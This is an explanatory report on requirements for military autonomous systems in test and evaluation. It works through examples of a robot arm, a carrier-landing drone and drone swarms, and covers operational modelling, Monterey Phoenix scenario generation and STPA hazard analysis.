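# Requirements for autonomous systems in test and evaluation: operational modelling, STPA, formal verification and task-based certification

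## Why are requirements for autonomous systems hard to write and test?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without continuous human control. Armed forces are buying such machines for use in the air, on land and at sea. Before fielding one, they put it through test and evaluation, which means running it under known conditions and comparing its behaviour with its requirements. A requirement is a testable statement of what a system must do or must never do.

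Developers build to requirements, and testers derive their tests from them. In theory, an outside firm could design an acceptable system from a good set of requirements alone, and a test organisation could use the same set to work out how to check the result. According to the US Department of Defense's non-binding *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), this can work for hardware, power and communications. It often fails for autonomous behaviour because the requirements are too broad or too narrow, they contradict each other, or nobody can devise a test for them.

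### Basic terms of testing and acquisition

The word "requirement" covers several kinds of document. *Best Practice for Effective Requirements and Measures for Autonomous Defense Systems* (Middleton, 2021), written for a US defence centre that advises programmes on test design, found no single Pentagon definition and concentrated on two levels. Government stakeholders write capability requirements, which describe the outcomes they need. The government or the developer then derives performance specifications, which set out functions, operating environment, interfaces and criteria for checking compliance, and usually go into the contract. "Detect 95% of expected threats for the next ten years" can be an acceptable capability requirement if another document defines the threats. It is too loose for a performance specification, because a contractor needs to know exactly which threats the system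 must detect and what their characteristics are.

Middleton's criteria for a good requirement are conventional. A requirement should be specific, verifiable, clear, accurate, feasible, necessary, consistent with the others, and explicit. An explicit requirement states the conditions under which it applies and those under which it does not. Autonomy complicates this last criterion the most.

Verification checks that a system meets its specification. Validation checks that it meets the sponsor's actual need, in conditions as realistic as possible. A lorry that carries its specified load at its specified speed passes verification but fails validation if it is too wide for the bridges on its route.

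Defence testing is divided in a similar way. Developmental testing looks for faults that engineers can fix while they build the system, and checks whether the system can meet its design requirements. Operational testing checks whether typical users can do the mission with it or, in the terms of the Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, whether it meets its "operational intent". Developmental testing is therefore closer to verification and operational testing to validation, though each can include both. Under Pentagon policy, developmental testers start work while the requirements are still in draft, to make sure that the key technical ones are measurable, testable and achievable. But the Department of Defense concedes that programmes for traditional systems have often kept this early involvement to a minimum.

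A concept of operations is a document that describes who will use a system, where and how. For a crewed vehicle, it is largely a text for people to read.

### What the operator used to supply

The specification for a crewed truck doesn't need to include "do not drive into the river", because drivers already know not to. Military requirements have long relied on this knowledge. As Middleton describes it, the equipment added speed, range, protection or firepower, and a soldier, sailor or pilot supplied the judgement and tactics. Without an operator, the judgement has to be built into the machine, so the requirements must specify it.

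Test staff have also relied on operators' training and common sense for many kinds of safety assurance, both on the test range and in the field, according to *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018), a survey by the Institute for Defense Analyses for the Pentagon. In an autonomous system, complex software takes over many of the operator's routine safety decisions, and during developmental testing that software probably still contains major bugs.

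Autonomous systems also need a more detailed concept of operations, earlier in the programme. Programmes have usually made a reasonable guess at how people would use a new system, settled the basic design, and worked out detailed tactics and training long afterwards. Haugh and colleagues argue that this order fails when the system partly operates itself, because the tactics are then part of the design and must be identified, verified and validated much earlier. According to the Department of Defense, concept of operations documents leave many concepts and assumptions unstated because human readers infer them correctly. Behaviour designers and testers need them in writing.

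Requirements based on human behaviour can specify too little or too much. Some writers describe the wanted behaviour by analogy with what a person would do. Haugh and colleagues identify this as a source of incomplete specifications, because the analogy relies on everything the person knows without listing it. Others write the human procedure into the requirement. The Department of Defense warns that stakeholders often do this without noticing, and that the efficient way for a machine to do a task may be very different from the human way.

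### Situations that nobody can list in advance

An autonomous system works in surroundings that its designers do not control, so when they write the requirements, they cannot know exactly what it will encounter. The Department of Defense estimates that there are billions to trillions of combinations of possible conditions and scenarios.

The department names ten weather factors (temperature, wind, sun angle and so on), about eight terrain factors and seven kinds of background clutter, from pedestrians to radio traffic. If, as a crude simplification, each factor can take only three values, the weather alone gives 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, combinations. Weather and terrain together give about 387 million, and all twenty-five factors give 3<sup>25</sup>, about 847 billion. At one trial per second, a test team would need nearly 27,000 years to try each combination once. This count leaves out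 the enemy, who in wartime will try to create conditions that nobody tested.

The department accepts that the coverage problem is not unique to autonomy. A crewed aircraft also meets weather that no test pilot saw. But in a crewed system, a person notices the unusual situation and adjusts. An autonomous system has to detect the situation and adjust by itself, so testers must evaluate these abilities too.

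Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) make a similar distinction in *Trustworthy Autonomy*. They hold that testers still need to identify the tasks, choose measurable outcomes, work out which conditions should affect those outcomes, and pick test points that support inferences about untested conditions. But autonomy weakens the standard technique for each step, and badly weakens the technique for the last. With an aircraft wing, an engineer can use physics to infer what happens between the speeds tested. A component trained by machine learning may have no physical model that predicts its output, so good behaviour at two test points is weak evidence about a third. Porter and colleagues conclude that testers have to understand how a system makes its decisions before they can say much about untested conditions.

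Simulation helps testers cover the large number of situations. The Department of Defense describes simulations that run faster than real time and can examine a system's performance over trillions of scenarios. But testers can judge whether the system behaved well in a run only if a requirement covers that situation, and more runs don't make up for a missing requirement.

Programmes can also make requirements easier to write and test by restricting where the system may operate. This is often sensible, but if the restrictions go too far, the requirement describes an environment too simple to be useful. This is why the department counts over-constrained conditions among the requirements problems.

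### The right action depends on the context

A requirement for a pump can be just a flow rate. An autonomous system is meant to decide what to do, and an action that is right in some circumstances is often wrong in others. A complete requirement therefore has to cover both the available actions and the circumstances in which each is correct.

Middleton gives an invented but realistic example of an uncrewed ground vehicle that screens a force of crewed vehicles, warns of threats and jams them electronically. A natural first requirement is that it keep its assigned place in the formation for 95% of manoeuvres, and the natural measure is the percentage of time it spends in place. If the vehicle scores badly, it may have misjudged its own position, which is a fault in perception. It may have swerved round a real obstacle, in which case it may have worked as intended. A safety rule may have held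 it back when the rule should not have applied. Or it may have been only a few metres out, which would not matter to a commander. The percentage does not distinguish between these four cases, only some of which are failures.

Middleton proposes that testers also record the actual spacing over time, the spacing that the vehicle perceived, and the status of its safety warnings, so that they can trace the cause. Measures for speed, range and weight are old and well understood, but testers have little tradition to draw on for perceiving, reasoning and deciding, because the existing measures were designed around human performance.

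### The robot arm

The Department of Defense shows how these difficulties combine in a simple example with no enemy, no weather and hardly any movement. A team of competent systems engineers who don't specialize in autonomy wants a robot arm to pick up a tool while avoiding the objects in its workspace. They have to turn "avoid objects" into a requirement.

The requirements for a robotic arm might start with two statements: the arm shall not contact objects, and the arm shall grasp the tool. A tester could check either one, but the arm cannot satisfy both because the tool is an object. A human reader hardly notices the conflict, since anyone told to fetch a spanner without touching anything understands that they may touch the spanner.

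The obvious fix is to make an exception for the tool, but this leads to more exceptions. The tool is lying on a bench, which the fingers may have to brush to get under the handle, and another object may be leaning against the tool. The engineers might instead list what the arm must avoid, and write that it "shall not contact the objects listed in reference X". This version is consistent and very easy to test. Testers can put each listed object in the workspace, run the arm, and record any contact.

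The list is also incomplete, because no list can include everything that might enter the workspace, such as a mug left on the bench or a hand reaching in. An arm that knocks over the mug has broken no requirement and can pass every test derived from the list, so verification succeeds even though validation fails. Engineers who specify each movement and each object have also done the design themselves, leaving the autonomy specialist nothing to decide.

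The team can also make the opposite mistake and specify too little. A reviewer marks "avoid objects" as untestable or not specific enough, and the engineers delete it. They do the same with every other statement about behaviour until only a top-level requirement remains, such as "the arm shall retrieve tools safely". This requirement is neither false nor contradictory, but it does not specify how close the arm may pass to a hand, whether it should stop or steer round an intruding object, or what it should do when it cannot identify something. The designer then has to decide these points, and the customer learns what was decided at delivery.

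A better requirement avoids both traps by specifying the decision. The department says requirements for autonomy should define which decisions the system must make, what knowledge it needs to make them, how to judge whether a decision was good, and the range of conditions in which it must make them. For the arm, a requirement could set a minimum distance from anything the arm has not identified as the tool or its support, a limit on contact force, a rule for when to stop, and a range of lighting and clutter. The designer would still choose the path and method. The rule for unidentified things would cover a mug that nobody foresaw, so the requirement would no longer depend on a complete list. The arm would still have to detect the mug, which is hard, but a tester can probe whether it does.

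### Does more careful drafting solve it?

Middleton makes the best case for careful drafting. The original requirement was "maintain assigned formation position". The rewritten one requires the vehicle to stay between 400 and 800 metres to the side of the nearest friendly vehicle and between 600 and 1,200 metres ahead or behind. The vehicle must also start and stop within ten seconds of that neighbour, match its velocity to within 5 metres per second and its direction to within ten degrees, and report when it is out of position and why. A tester could plan trials directly from the rewritten version, but not from the original.

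But if the text is read literally, as a machine would read it, two of its rules can conflict. A vehicle that is out of position has to move into place at more than 10 metres per second, and it also has to stay within 5 metres per second of its neighbour's velocity. If the neighbour is standing still, no speed satisfies both rules. Any human reader will take the catch-up rule as an exception to the matching rule, just as they would exempt the spanner, but the text doesn't state that exception.

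The jamming requirement shares the robot arm's other flaw. The vague draft required "adequate" jamming of "priority" threats at minimum power. Middleton replaces the adjectives with numbers and a priority table, and caps transmitted power at half a watt when no threat in the table is within 130% of its stated range. The cap keeps the vehicle quiet when it has no reason to transmit, but it also keeps the vehicle quiet near a new enemy radar that has not yet been added to the table.

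The detailed versions are still far better than the vague ones. A team can find and fix a conflict between two numbers, whereas a word like "adequate" only postpones the argument until acceptance. But the example suggests that drafting skill alone is not enough, because each added requirement can conflict with the existing ones, and reading through a list does not reveal what is missing from it.

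### Requirements risk and the practices against it

Requirements risk is the risk that a system meets its written requirements and is still unfit, or that nobody can test the requirements. The arm with the list of objects could meet its requirements and still be unfit, while the one sentence about safety written for the other arm may be impossible to test. Larger systems can also be unfit because parts that pass separately clash when combined. The Department of Defense gives the examples of an underwater communications array that interferes with a sonar sensor and a navigation algorithm whose assumptions about the terrain do not match what the perception algorithm can detect.

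The sources give little evidence of how often requirements problems make real programmes fail. The arm is a textbook example, Middleton calls the ground vehicle notional, and the department gives no figures when it says that people often cite requirements management as a major cause of project failure. The support is mostly agreement among practitioners. According to the *Autonomous Systems* page of the Department of War (the Department of Defense's newer name), the Pentagon's developmental test office has worked on testing autonomy for more than ten years and sponsored workshops in 2015, 2019 and 2022. The practitioners' agreement is not fully independent, because the centre that published Middleton's paper also leads that office's effort to collect best practices. The logical argument doesn't depend on statistics, because anyone can check that the two statements about the arm conflict.

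Against the requirements problem the Department of Defense lists ten practices:

| Practice | In brief |
|---|---|
| Scientific test and analysis techniques | Statistical design of tests, to learn more from fewer trials |
| Operational modelling | A structured description of the system's roles, tasks, workflows and interactions |
| Open system architecture | Modules with standard interfaces, which also give testers a view inside |
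| Autonomy requirements and specifications | Drafting advice, such as stating what the system should do and not how |
| Live, virtual and constructive testing | Mixing real equipment, simulators with human users and wholly simulated forces |
| Formal verification | Mathematical proof that a model or program has a precisely stated property |
| System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | A hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control as well as broken parts |
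| Human performance standards | Judging the machine by standards already proven for human operators |
| Task-based certification | Approval for named tasks under stated conditions, with more tasks as evidence grows |
| Human-autonomy team performance | Measuring how well people and machines work together |

A summary matrix in the same guidebook also lists an end-to-end test process and early development on small, cheap platforms as broader practices that help.

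Several of the ten, including better statistics, modular hardware and mixed simulation, make it easier to test a requirement that is already well written. Human performance standards provide a ready-made criterion, but only for tasks that have a relevant human standard. Team measures address the part of the problem that involves people. The drafting advice, which includes checking for internal conflicts and recording assumed operating constraints, is sound, but it does not explain how a team would find a conflict or an assumption it has overlooked.

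Operational modelling, STPA, formal verification and task-based certification each address a different problem with the requirements in the robot arm example. Operational modelling describes the task the designer must build for. STPA helps find missing constraints, such as the one about the hand in the workspace. Formal verification checks precisely stated requirements and can reveal two that no system could satisfy together. Task-based certification bases acceptance on showing that the system can do a named job, instead of checking requirements one by one.

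The four methods are also used at different stages of a programme. Operational modelling is part of the acquisition and development strategy, while the requirements are still being written. Formal verification is part of the test strategy, when the programme decides what kinds of evidence to collect. The department places STPA in test planning, before the trials, although a missing constraint is easier to add while the design can still change. Task-based certification comes during data analysis and evaluation, when officials use the results to decide what the system may do.

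## How does operational modelling turn a mission into testable requirements?

Operational modelling replaces part of the prose in a concept of operations with a structured description of who does what, using what information and in what order. The team then derives requirements and tests from that description. Omissions are easier to notice in a model than in a prose statement such as "the aircraft returns to the ship", because the team has to specify a next step for every possible outcome.

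The Department of Defense borrows several steps from software development. The team defines use cases, each describing one job the system does for its users, and draws the main tasks as storyboards. It writes out the procedures that link the system to other equipment and people, and breaks each operation into separate behaviours that a developer can build. Operators and end users then check the storyboards, the workflows and the assumptions behind them.

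### A carrier landing

For example, an uncrewed aircraft may have to land on an aircraft carrier. It descends towards a moving deck, where its hook should catch a wire stretched across the landing area. If conditions go wrong on the way down, it has to abort the landing, climb away, and either try again or fly to an airfield ashore. All figures in this example are illustrative.

The use case is "land on the ship after a mission", and the storyboard needs five panels. The ship clears the aircraft to approach. The aircraft descends. Over the last mile it keeps checking whether to continue. It lands or aborts. After an abort, it tries again or diverts to the airfield.

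The workflow includes the other actors. The ship sends its position, its motion and the wind over the deck. The deck crew report whether the landing area is clear or foul (blocked by a person, a vehicle or another aircraft). A landing officer can order an abort at any moment. The weather also goes into the model as an actor, because every other actor has to respond to it.

On final approach, the aircraft must receive the crosswind, the deck status, its remaining fuel and any order from the landing officer. It decides whether to land or abort and, after an abort, whether to try again or divert. The model covers crosswinds from 0 to 20 knots, with a landing limit of 10 knots, and fuel loads from 600 to 1,500 kilograms. Reaching the airfield takes 800 kilograms of fuel, including a reserve, and another approach takes 150 kilograms.

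An operator looking at the fifth panel might object that an aircraft can't always go straight back to the approach path, because others may be waiting. Time in the queue could raise the fuel needed for another approach from 150 kilograms to 220. An engineer working from the prose would have had little reason to ask about a queue.

The last step is to break "abort" into a series of actions: measure the crosswind, compare it with the limit, add power, climb, and tell the ship. Any of these can fail separately, so testers should record each one.

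### Writing the requirements

Four draft requirements follow from the model, each with a test.

| | Draft requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Crosswind | On final approach, abort the landing when the crosswind, averaged over three seconds, exceeds the limit of 10 knots | Raise the simulated crosswind from 8 to 12 knots at several distances from the deck. The aircraft should climb away when the average passes 10, and not before |
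| 2. Deck | On final approach, abort when the deck is foul or the last deck report is more than two seconds old | Cut the data link just after a "clear" report. The aircraft should abort after two seconds |
| 3. Another try | After an abort, start another approach only if at least 800 kg should remain at the end of it; otherwise divert | Force one abort at 960 kg and another at 940 kg. The aircraft may try again after the first and should divert after the second |
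| 4. Low fuel | With less than 800 kg on board, land on the ship | Start an approach with 780 kg in light wind. The aircraft should land and not head for the shore |

The crosswind requirement started as "abort the landing when crosswind exceeds the limit". That wording leaves it unclear whether one brief gust of 11 knots counts, so the team had to add an averaging period. The test also covers crosswinds above and below the limit, because an aircraft that aborts too readily is also unfit.

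The Department of Defense's first drafting rule is to state what the system should do and leave the designer to work out how. None of the four requirements names a wind sensor or a control method. The exception is when the method is itself a need. For example, an aircraft climbing away from a carrier has to follow the route other pilots expect, so a full specification would include that route.

Another rule is to define which decisions belong to the machine. Here the aircraft decides whether to land based on wind, deck status and fuel, and the landing officer can overrule a decision to land. The department also wants clear boundaries between the autonomy, fault management and runtime assurance. Runtime assurance is a simpler, checkable monitor that overrides the main controller before the controller breaks a safety limit. Either the main controller or the monitor could watch the crosswind,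 and if the documents don't assign that job, each supplier may leave it to the other.

The team should also write down its assumptions. The 800-kilogram figure depends on the distance to the airfield and the headwind, so it becomes wrong if the ship sails further out. Each requirement should reflect the minimum capability needed, so the 10-knot limit should come from the weather in which the ship has to operate, even if the best available controller could manage 15. To keep terms consistent, the department recommends ontologies, which are formal vocabularies, and a 2024 engineering standard for describing robot tasks. It also wants people with experience of testing autonomous behaviour to be involved from the start of drafting.

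The first two requirements resemble the "negative requirements" described in *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Fasano and Silva, 2026). These state what a system must never do, including the conditions in which it must abort. Fasano and Silva argue that defence programmes mostly write down what a system must do, while prohibitions tend to stay implicit in safety analyses and policy documents, where nobody traces them to a design feature or a test. They propose making these prohibitions formal requirements and rechecking them after every software update. The proposal is sensible, but it rests on a qualitative study of literature and cases that did not measure whether programmes that do this get better results.

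The remaining rule is to check for conflicts, and the four draft requirements contain one. Suppose the aircraft aborts with 960 kilograms of fuel on board. Its predicted fuel after another approach is 810 kilograms, so it tries again, but the queue is long and it uses 220. On final approach, with 740 kilograms left and a 12-knot crosswind, it must abort under requirement 1 but land under requirement 4. Formal verification can prove whether such a conflict exists anywhere in the modelled ranges, but only the operators can decide which requirement should take priority.

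### Generating every sequence

A storyboard shows the sequence its author had in mind. Engineers can go further with an executable behaviour model, which a computer can run. In *Mars Sample Recovery Helicopter Aerial Mode Commander Design Using Executable Models*, Jones-Wilson, Karagoz and colleagues (2026) compare an ordinary diagram to a blueprint and an executable model to a running prototype. They built an executable model in SysML, a standard modelling language, for the software that switches a Mars helicopter between phases of flight. As in the carrier landing, the right response depended on timing. The helicopter was to ignore faults immediately after take-off, but to land at once if a fault occurred in a phase where landing improved its chances of survival.

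Monterey Phoenix, a modelling language and tool from the US Naval Postgraduate School, generates the scenarios that someone would otherwise have to choose before running a model. The school's *Intuitive NPS-Developed Behavior Analysis Tool Now Accessible to the Public* describes the tool as free and open-source and dates its first online release to 2015.

The modeller describes what each actor can do as a set of events, separately from the other actors. In the two basic relations between events, one event comes before another or includes it, as "abort" includes "climb". The modeller then adds the interactions between actors as constraints, and the program generates every sequence of events that the constraints permit. In a small example from *Exposing Bad Behavior in Operational Systems* (Philips, 2024), one actor has five possible paths and another has three. This gives fifteen combinations,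 which two constraints between the actors reduce to five.

The same counting works for the carrier landing. The crosswind is within or over the limit, the deck is clear or foul, and the fuel is above or below 800 kilograms, which makes eight situations. In each, the aircraft can land or abort, so a single approach has sixteen combinations. Requirements 1, 2 and 4 allow only six.

Three of the eight situations are missing from the output, and the modeller has to notice this. In all three, fuel is low and the crosswind is too strong, the deck is foul, or both. One requirement then demands a landing and another forbids it, so no sequence is permitted. The operators might accept a landing in too much wind, but they would hardly accept one on a deck with people on it, so the two conflicts probably need different resolutions.

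The opposite problem appears in good conditions. With light wind, a clear deck and plenty of fuel, two sequences remain, because the four requirements in the table allow the aircraft either to land or to abort. It could abort its first approach in perfect weather, fly to the airfield and still meet all four. The team needs a fifth requirement that the aircraft must land when no abort condition applies.

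*Verification and Validation of Behavior Models Using Lightweight Formal Methods* (Giammarco and Giles, 2018) describes this kind of result in models that students built, some while still at high school. The unwanted behaviours were "consistent with known requirements, but violated stakeholder intent". Giammarco's *System Behavior Specification Verification and Validation (V&V)* reports that the tool's designers originally wanted to map out intended behaviour exhaustively, and that students and researchers were surprised when the output also included plausible sequences that nobody on a project had thought of.

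Monterey Phoenix generates every permitted sequence of events up to a scope, a limit that the user sets on how often a loop can repeat. The limit is needed because the number of sequences grows rapidly with each repeat. With the fifth requirement added, one approach to the carrier has five permitted outcomes, three of them aborts. If the aircraft can try again after each abort, there are 15 possible sequences of two approaches, 45 of three and 98,415 of ten.

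Revill (2016), in *UAV Swarm Behavior Modeling for Early Exposure of Failure Modes*, puts the usual scope at three. The justification is the small scope hypothesis that most errors in a model show up in small examples. Revill cites a check from Giammarco's doctoral work, done with a different tool, in which scope 20 produced no behaviour that was absent at scope 3. This is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee the same result for other models. For example, a run limited to three approaches would miss a fuel problem that arose only after four aborts in a row.

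### What the drone models exposed

Revill's study modelled a swarm of small fixed-wing drones searching for people in distress. It added seven failures one at a time, including a failed autopilot, lost satellite navigation and a flight outside the permitted area. Another was "bingo fuel", when a drone has just enough fuel left to get home. The planned response was to return to the launch point or land automatically.

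The generated sequences showed that this response was incomplete. Revill noticed drones turning for home just after finding a possible target. Giammarco (2017), in *Verification and Validation of Behavior Models using Lightweight Formal Methods*, describes another sequence from the same study, in which a drone reaches bingo fuel, then finds a new target and starts to track it. That drone might crash before it gets home. In both cases, nobody had decided whether continuing the search took priority over getting the aircraft back.

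Giammarco derives three alternative requirements from the second sequence. The drone could track only targets it found before bingo fuel, ask the operator for permission to track one found later, or report the target's last known location and continue home. Revill reasoned that a life is worth more than a drone, and modelled an option for the operator to let the drone keep tracking until its fuel ran out. In another version, a neighbouring drone took over. A tester could check any of these, whereas the original plan had no criterion for judging a drone that found someone on its way home.

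Revill also found that the drone's routine for returning home deleted its planned waypoints after a breach of the permitted area but kept them after a lost link to the payload, although the routine was supposed to be the same in both cases. This inconsistency was noticed only when the failures were combined in one model. But generating sequences for all the failures at once made the output extremely difficult to inspect, so Revill recommended working through the failures in stages.

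Some unexpected sequences are useful. Giammarco (2018), in *Verification and Validation (V&V) of System Behavior Specifications*, modelled a drone that delivers a payload to a vessel. In one sequence, the drone never found the vessel but dropped the payload anyway. The modeller had not intended this, but it raised the reasonable question of whether a drone that has to turn back should drop its payload at maximum range for the vessel to collect. By contrast, *Acquisition Decision Support with Monterey Phoenix* treats the unexpected sequences in a search-and-rescue model for the Aquaticus competition as errors. It reports two sequences that broke the game's rules in three places, and a corrected model with eight valid sequences.

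Philips presents the case closest to a real programme. Two underwater drones survey neighbouring areas and then meet to exchange information. After pruning, the model had 4,617 outcomes, including one in which both drones are lost. The first drone hits an object it has not detected. The second receives no message from it, treats the first area as unsurveyed, goes there to finish the survey and hits the same object. A model of a single drone would not have shown this failure, because each drone behaves reasonably on its own.

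The missing requirement concerned what a drone should do if its partner never reports. The programme could prioritise surveying the whole area or identifying the targets already found, and it chose the complete survey. This choice sends the second drone into the area where the first was lost, so Philips suggests offsetting the survey tracks to reduce the chance of it hitting the same object.

### Evidence that it pays

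Philips also reports that building and checking the reusable models took four weeks and cost $30,000, and that analysing the results and finding the problem took one week and cost $6,000. The chance of a catastrophic collision in a 24-hour mission was 0.7%, and there was a 50% chance that the second drone's track would pass close enough to hit the same object. Replacement would cost $1.5 million. If that is the price of one drone, the expected loss from the second collision is about $5,250 per mission, and the $36,000 would be recovered after about seven missions. This estimate is generous because it assumes that offsetting the tracks removes the whole risk and costs nothing.

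Few of the benefits claimed for this kind of work have been measured. Operational modelling overlaps with model-based systems engineering (MBSE), in which linked models replace documents as the main record of a design. Henderson and Salado (2021), in *Value and benefits of model-based systems engineering (MBSE)*, reviewed the benefits that published papers claim for MBSE. They sorted the claims by whether the benefit was measured, observed without formal measurement, merely perceived, or supported only by other references. Two thirds of the claimed benefits were only perceived, and just two papers reported measurements. Philips cites what appears to be the same review and gives the number of papers as 847, of which 360 mentioned the method's "potential".

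Henderson and Salado called the evidence inconclusive, so the benefits may still be real. Two years later, in *Towards Developing Metrics to Evaluate Digital Engineering*, Henderson, McDermott and colleagues (2023) still found that researchers had done little to show the value empirically. The Mars helicopter provides a case from a working project, which Jones-Wilson and colleagues note is rare. Its team used the models during early design and put the modelled logic into a released version of the flight software. But the project ended just after its preliminary design review, so the savings in generating code and test cases are still only expected.

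None of these studies isolates the effect of operational modelling on an autonomous system. That would require comparing how many requirements faults two similar teams missed, one using the models and one using ordinary documents. The Monterey Phoenix examples come largely from the school that developed the tool, and they don't show how many of the same problems an experienced operator would have spotted in a review. Giammarco has recommended testing the approach on a real system to see whether it exposes real requirements, and measuring its value to a programme office in time or dollars. The Department of Defense lists less redesign and fewer misunderstandings among the benefits of operational modelling, but gives no figures for either.

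The case for modelling an autonomous system's mission therefore rests mainly on worked examples. They show that the method can expose a missing or contradictory requirement before anyone builds the system, and at $36,000 it costs much less than a lost vehicle. It is still unknown how often it exposes such problems, and how much it finds that a careful review would miss.

### What a model leaves out

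The Department of Defense warns that a model will be less accurate if expert input is unavailable, incomplete or wrong. The department also expects a good model to let testers evaluate behaviour without being experts in the mission, but such testers may not recognise an expert's mistake. If the operator in the carrier example forgot to mention the queue, the fuel tests would use 150 kilograms and the aircraft would pass them.

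The model also has to be kept up to date, or it will describe the wrong mission. If the carrier moves to an area where the nearest airfield is twice as far away, the 800-kilogram figure changes, and so do requirements 3 and 4 and their tests. A team can find the affected tests quickly if it has recorded which requirement came from which assumption.

The hardest problem is that modellers may leave out an event they didn't think of. Revill recounts a demonstration at a military exercise in 2010, when a large sea hawk attacked and disabled a small drone. Monterey Phoenix could have generated that sequence only if someone had included wildlife among the actors. Revill suggests that even a vague "environment" actor can help, because seeing it at a critical step may prompt an expert to think of specific cases. The carrier model has a weather actor but no event in which the ship turns during the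 final approach, although a turn would change the crosswind and move the deck at the same time. Raising the scope would only repeat events already in the model, so it would not produce that turn.

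## How is STPA applied to an autonomous system?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from unacceptable outcomes, such as a lost aircraft, whereas an operational model starts from what the system should do. Analysts work back from these outcomes to the commands that could cause them, and then to the reasons a machine or a person might give such a command. Their findings become new requirements. In the carrier landing example, they can discover how an aircraft with no broken parts might keep rejecting a safe landing until it runs out of fuel.

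### Accidents without a broken part

STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes safety as a control problem. A person, program, design feature or regulation has to keep the system within limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Losses occur when this control is inadequate, which can happen even when every part works as designed.

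Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the lander's legs detected touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers could expect this, but it was missing from the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not due to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. In their account, Leveson and Thomas say the software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

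In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev airliner touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not trip. Without that signal, the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, would not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers would deploy and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment. The interlock, which was meant to keep the reversers shut until the aircraft was on the ground, had worked correctly.

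Older methods of hazard analysis focus on failures. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each component could fail and trace the effects. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work back through the combinations of events, joined by "and" and "or", that could produce it. If they know how often each part fails, they can calculate how likely the accident is. Leveson and Thomas accept that these methods' assumptions hold well enough for older electromechanical systems. But software does not fail at random as a worn valve does. An analyst could write "software shuts down engines too early" into a fault tree, but would need another way to discover that this could happen.

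### Losses and hazards

The first step is to agree on the losses and hazards. A loss involves anything the stakeholders value and are unwilling to lose, which can include a mission or its data as well as lives and equipment. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas separate the two because designers control only part of what leads to a loss. For example, the designers of a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material, but not whether the wind carries that material to a city.

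For the carrier landing, the losses could be death or injury, damage to the aircraft or ship, and an unfinished mission. Three hazards could lead to them:

- H-1: The aircraft is in flight without enough fuel to reach a place where it can land.
- H-2: The aircraft comes too close to people, other aircraft or the ship's structure.
- H-3: The aircraft touches down in conditions beyond its landing limits.

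"The wind sensor fails" is a possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on the list of hazards. Leveson and Thomas warn that a team that names causes this early tends to overlook the less obvious ones. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the hazards are supposed to define what unsafe means. A team can usually manage at most about seven to ten hazards.

The team then inverts each hazard to get a system-level constraint. H-1 becomes "the aircraft must always have enough fuel to reach a place where it can land". Some constraints cover what should happen if prevention fails. For example, the crew must learn immediately when the fuel drops below that amount.

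### The control structure

In the second step, analysts draw the system as a set of control loops. A controller sends commands, called control actions, to whatever it controls, and receives feedback. Controllers with more authority go higher in the diagram. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, divides each controller into two parts. The process model is the controller's current picture of what it controls, built from feedback and other information. The control algorithm is the rule the controller uses to choose an action based on that picture. A human controller has a mental model and a way of making decisions in place of these two parts.

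Bowers and Thomas (2023), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, use a hypothetical aborted landing to teach the method. They give the X-47B, an uncrewed aircraft that the US Navy tested on carriers, as the kind of aircraft they mean. In their three-level diagram, a remote operator supervises an autonomous controller, which flies the physical aircraft. For the carrier model, this structure adds a person who can order the aircraft to land when its own software would abort.

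Drawing the diagram can correct a team's idea of its own system. In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, McCafferty and Bumgardner analysed a remotely piloted 1:8.5 scale model of an Airbus A320 for the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. They started from the engineers' block diagram and kept nearly every box, which gave them no useful hierarchy. They had also mistaken a "Datalink Management Unit" for a controller, and removed it when they went through the components with the design engineers and learned that it was an ethernet switch.

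### Unsafe control actions

The third step is to work out when each control action would lead to a hazard. Whether an abort is safe depends on the context, so each entry has to state that context. Analysts consider four types of unsafe control action, shown here for the abort command. The low-fuel case comes from Bowers and Thomas, and the other three are illustrative.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
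|---|---|---|
| Not given | The aircraft does not abort when the deck is foul | H-2 |
| Given | The aircraft aborts when its fuel is too low | H-1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The aircraft aborts when it is already too low to climb clear of the ship | H-2 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The aircraft keeps climbing into the height where others are waiting to land | H-2 |

Analysts repeat this for every command from every controller, including people. In the Dutch project, McCafferty and Bumgardner examined 33 control actions and found 73 ways they could be unsafe. One was raising the flaps at low speed, which could cause a loss of control.

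The wording of a control action affects how much work follows. McCafferty and Bumgardner give the example of a "pedal input", which could steer the nosewheel, apply the brakes or move the rudder, depending on the situation. Listing "rudder input" separately makes it clear what the command affects. They also treat a command with no unsafe version as a sign that it is defined too broadly or too specifically.

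### Why the aircraft aborts

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur. In Bowers and Thomas's example, the aircraft does not measure the crosswind at the landing site because somebody considered the measurement redundant. The software relies instead on sideslip, the angle between the direction the aircraft's nose points and the direction it moves through the air. This design assumes that sideslip at altitude is a good guide to the crosswind at the landing site. When sideslip is high, the software therefore registers too much crosswind and follows its rule to abort immediately.

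For the carrier, suppose the crosswind is 14 knots at 200 metres and 7 knots over the deck, where the limit is 10. The aircraft has 700 kilograms of fuel, 100 less than it needs to reach the airfield with its reserve intact. It should land, but it aborts the landing.

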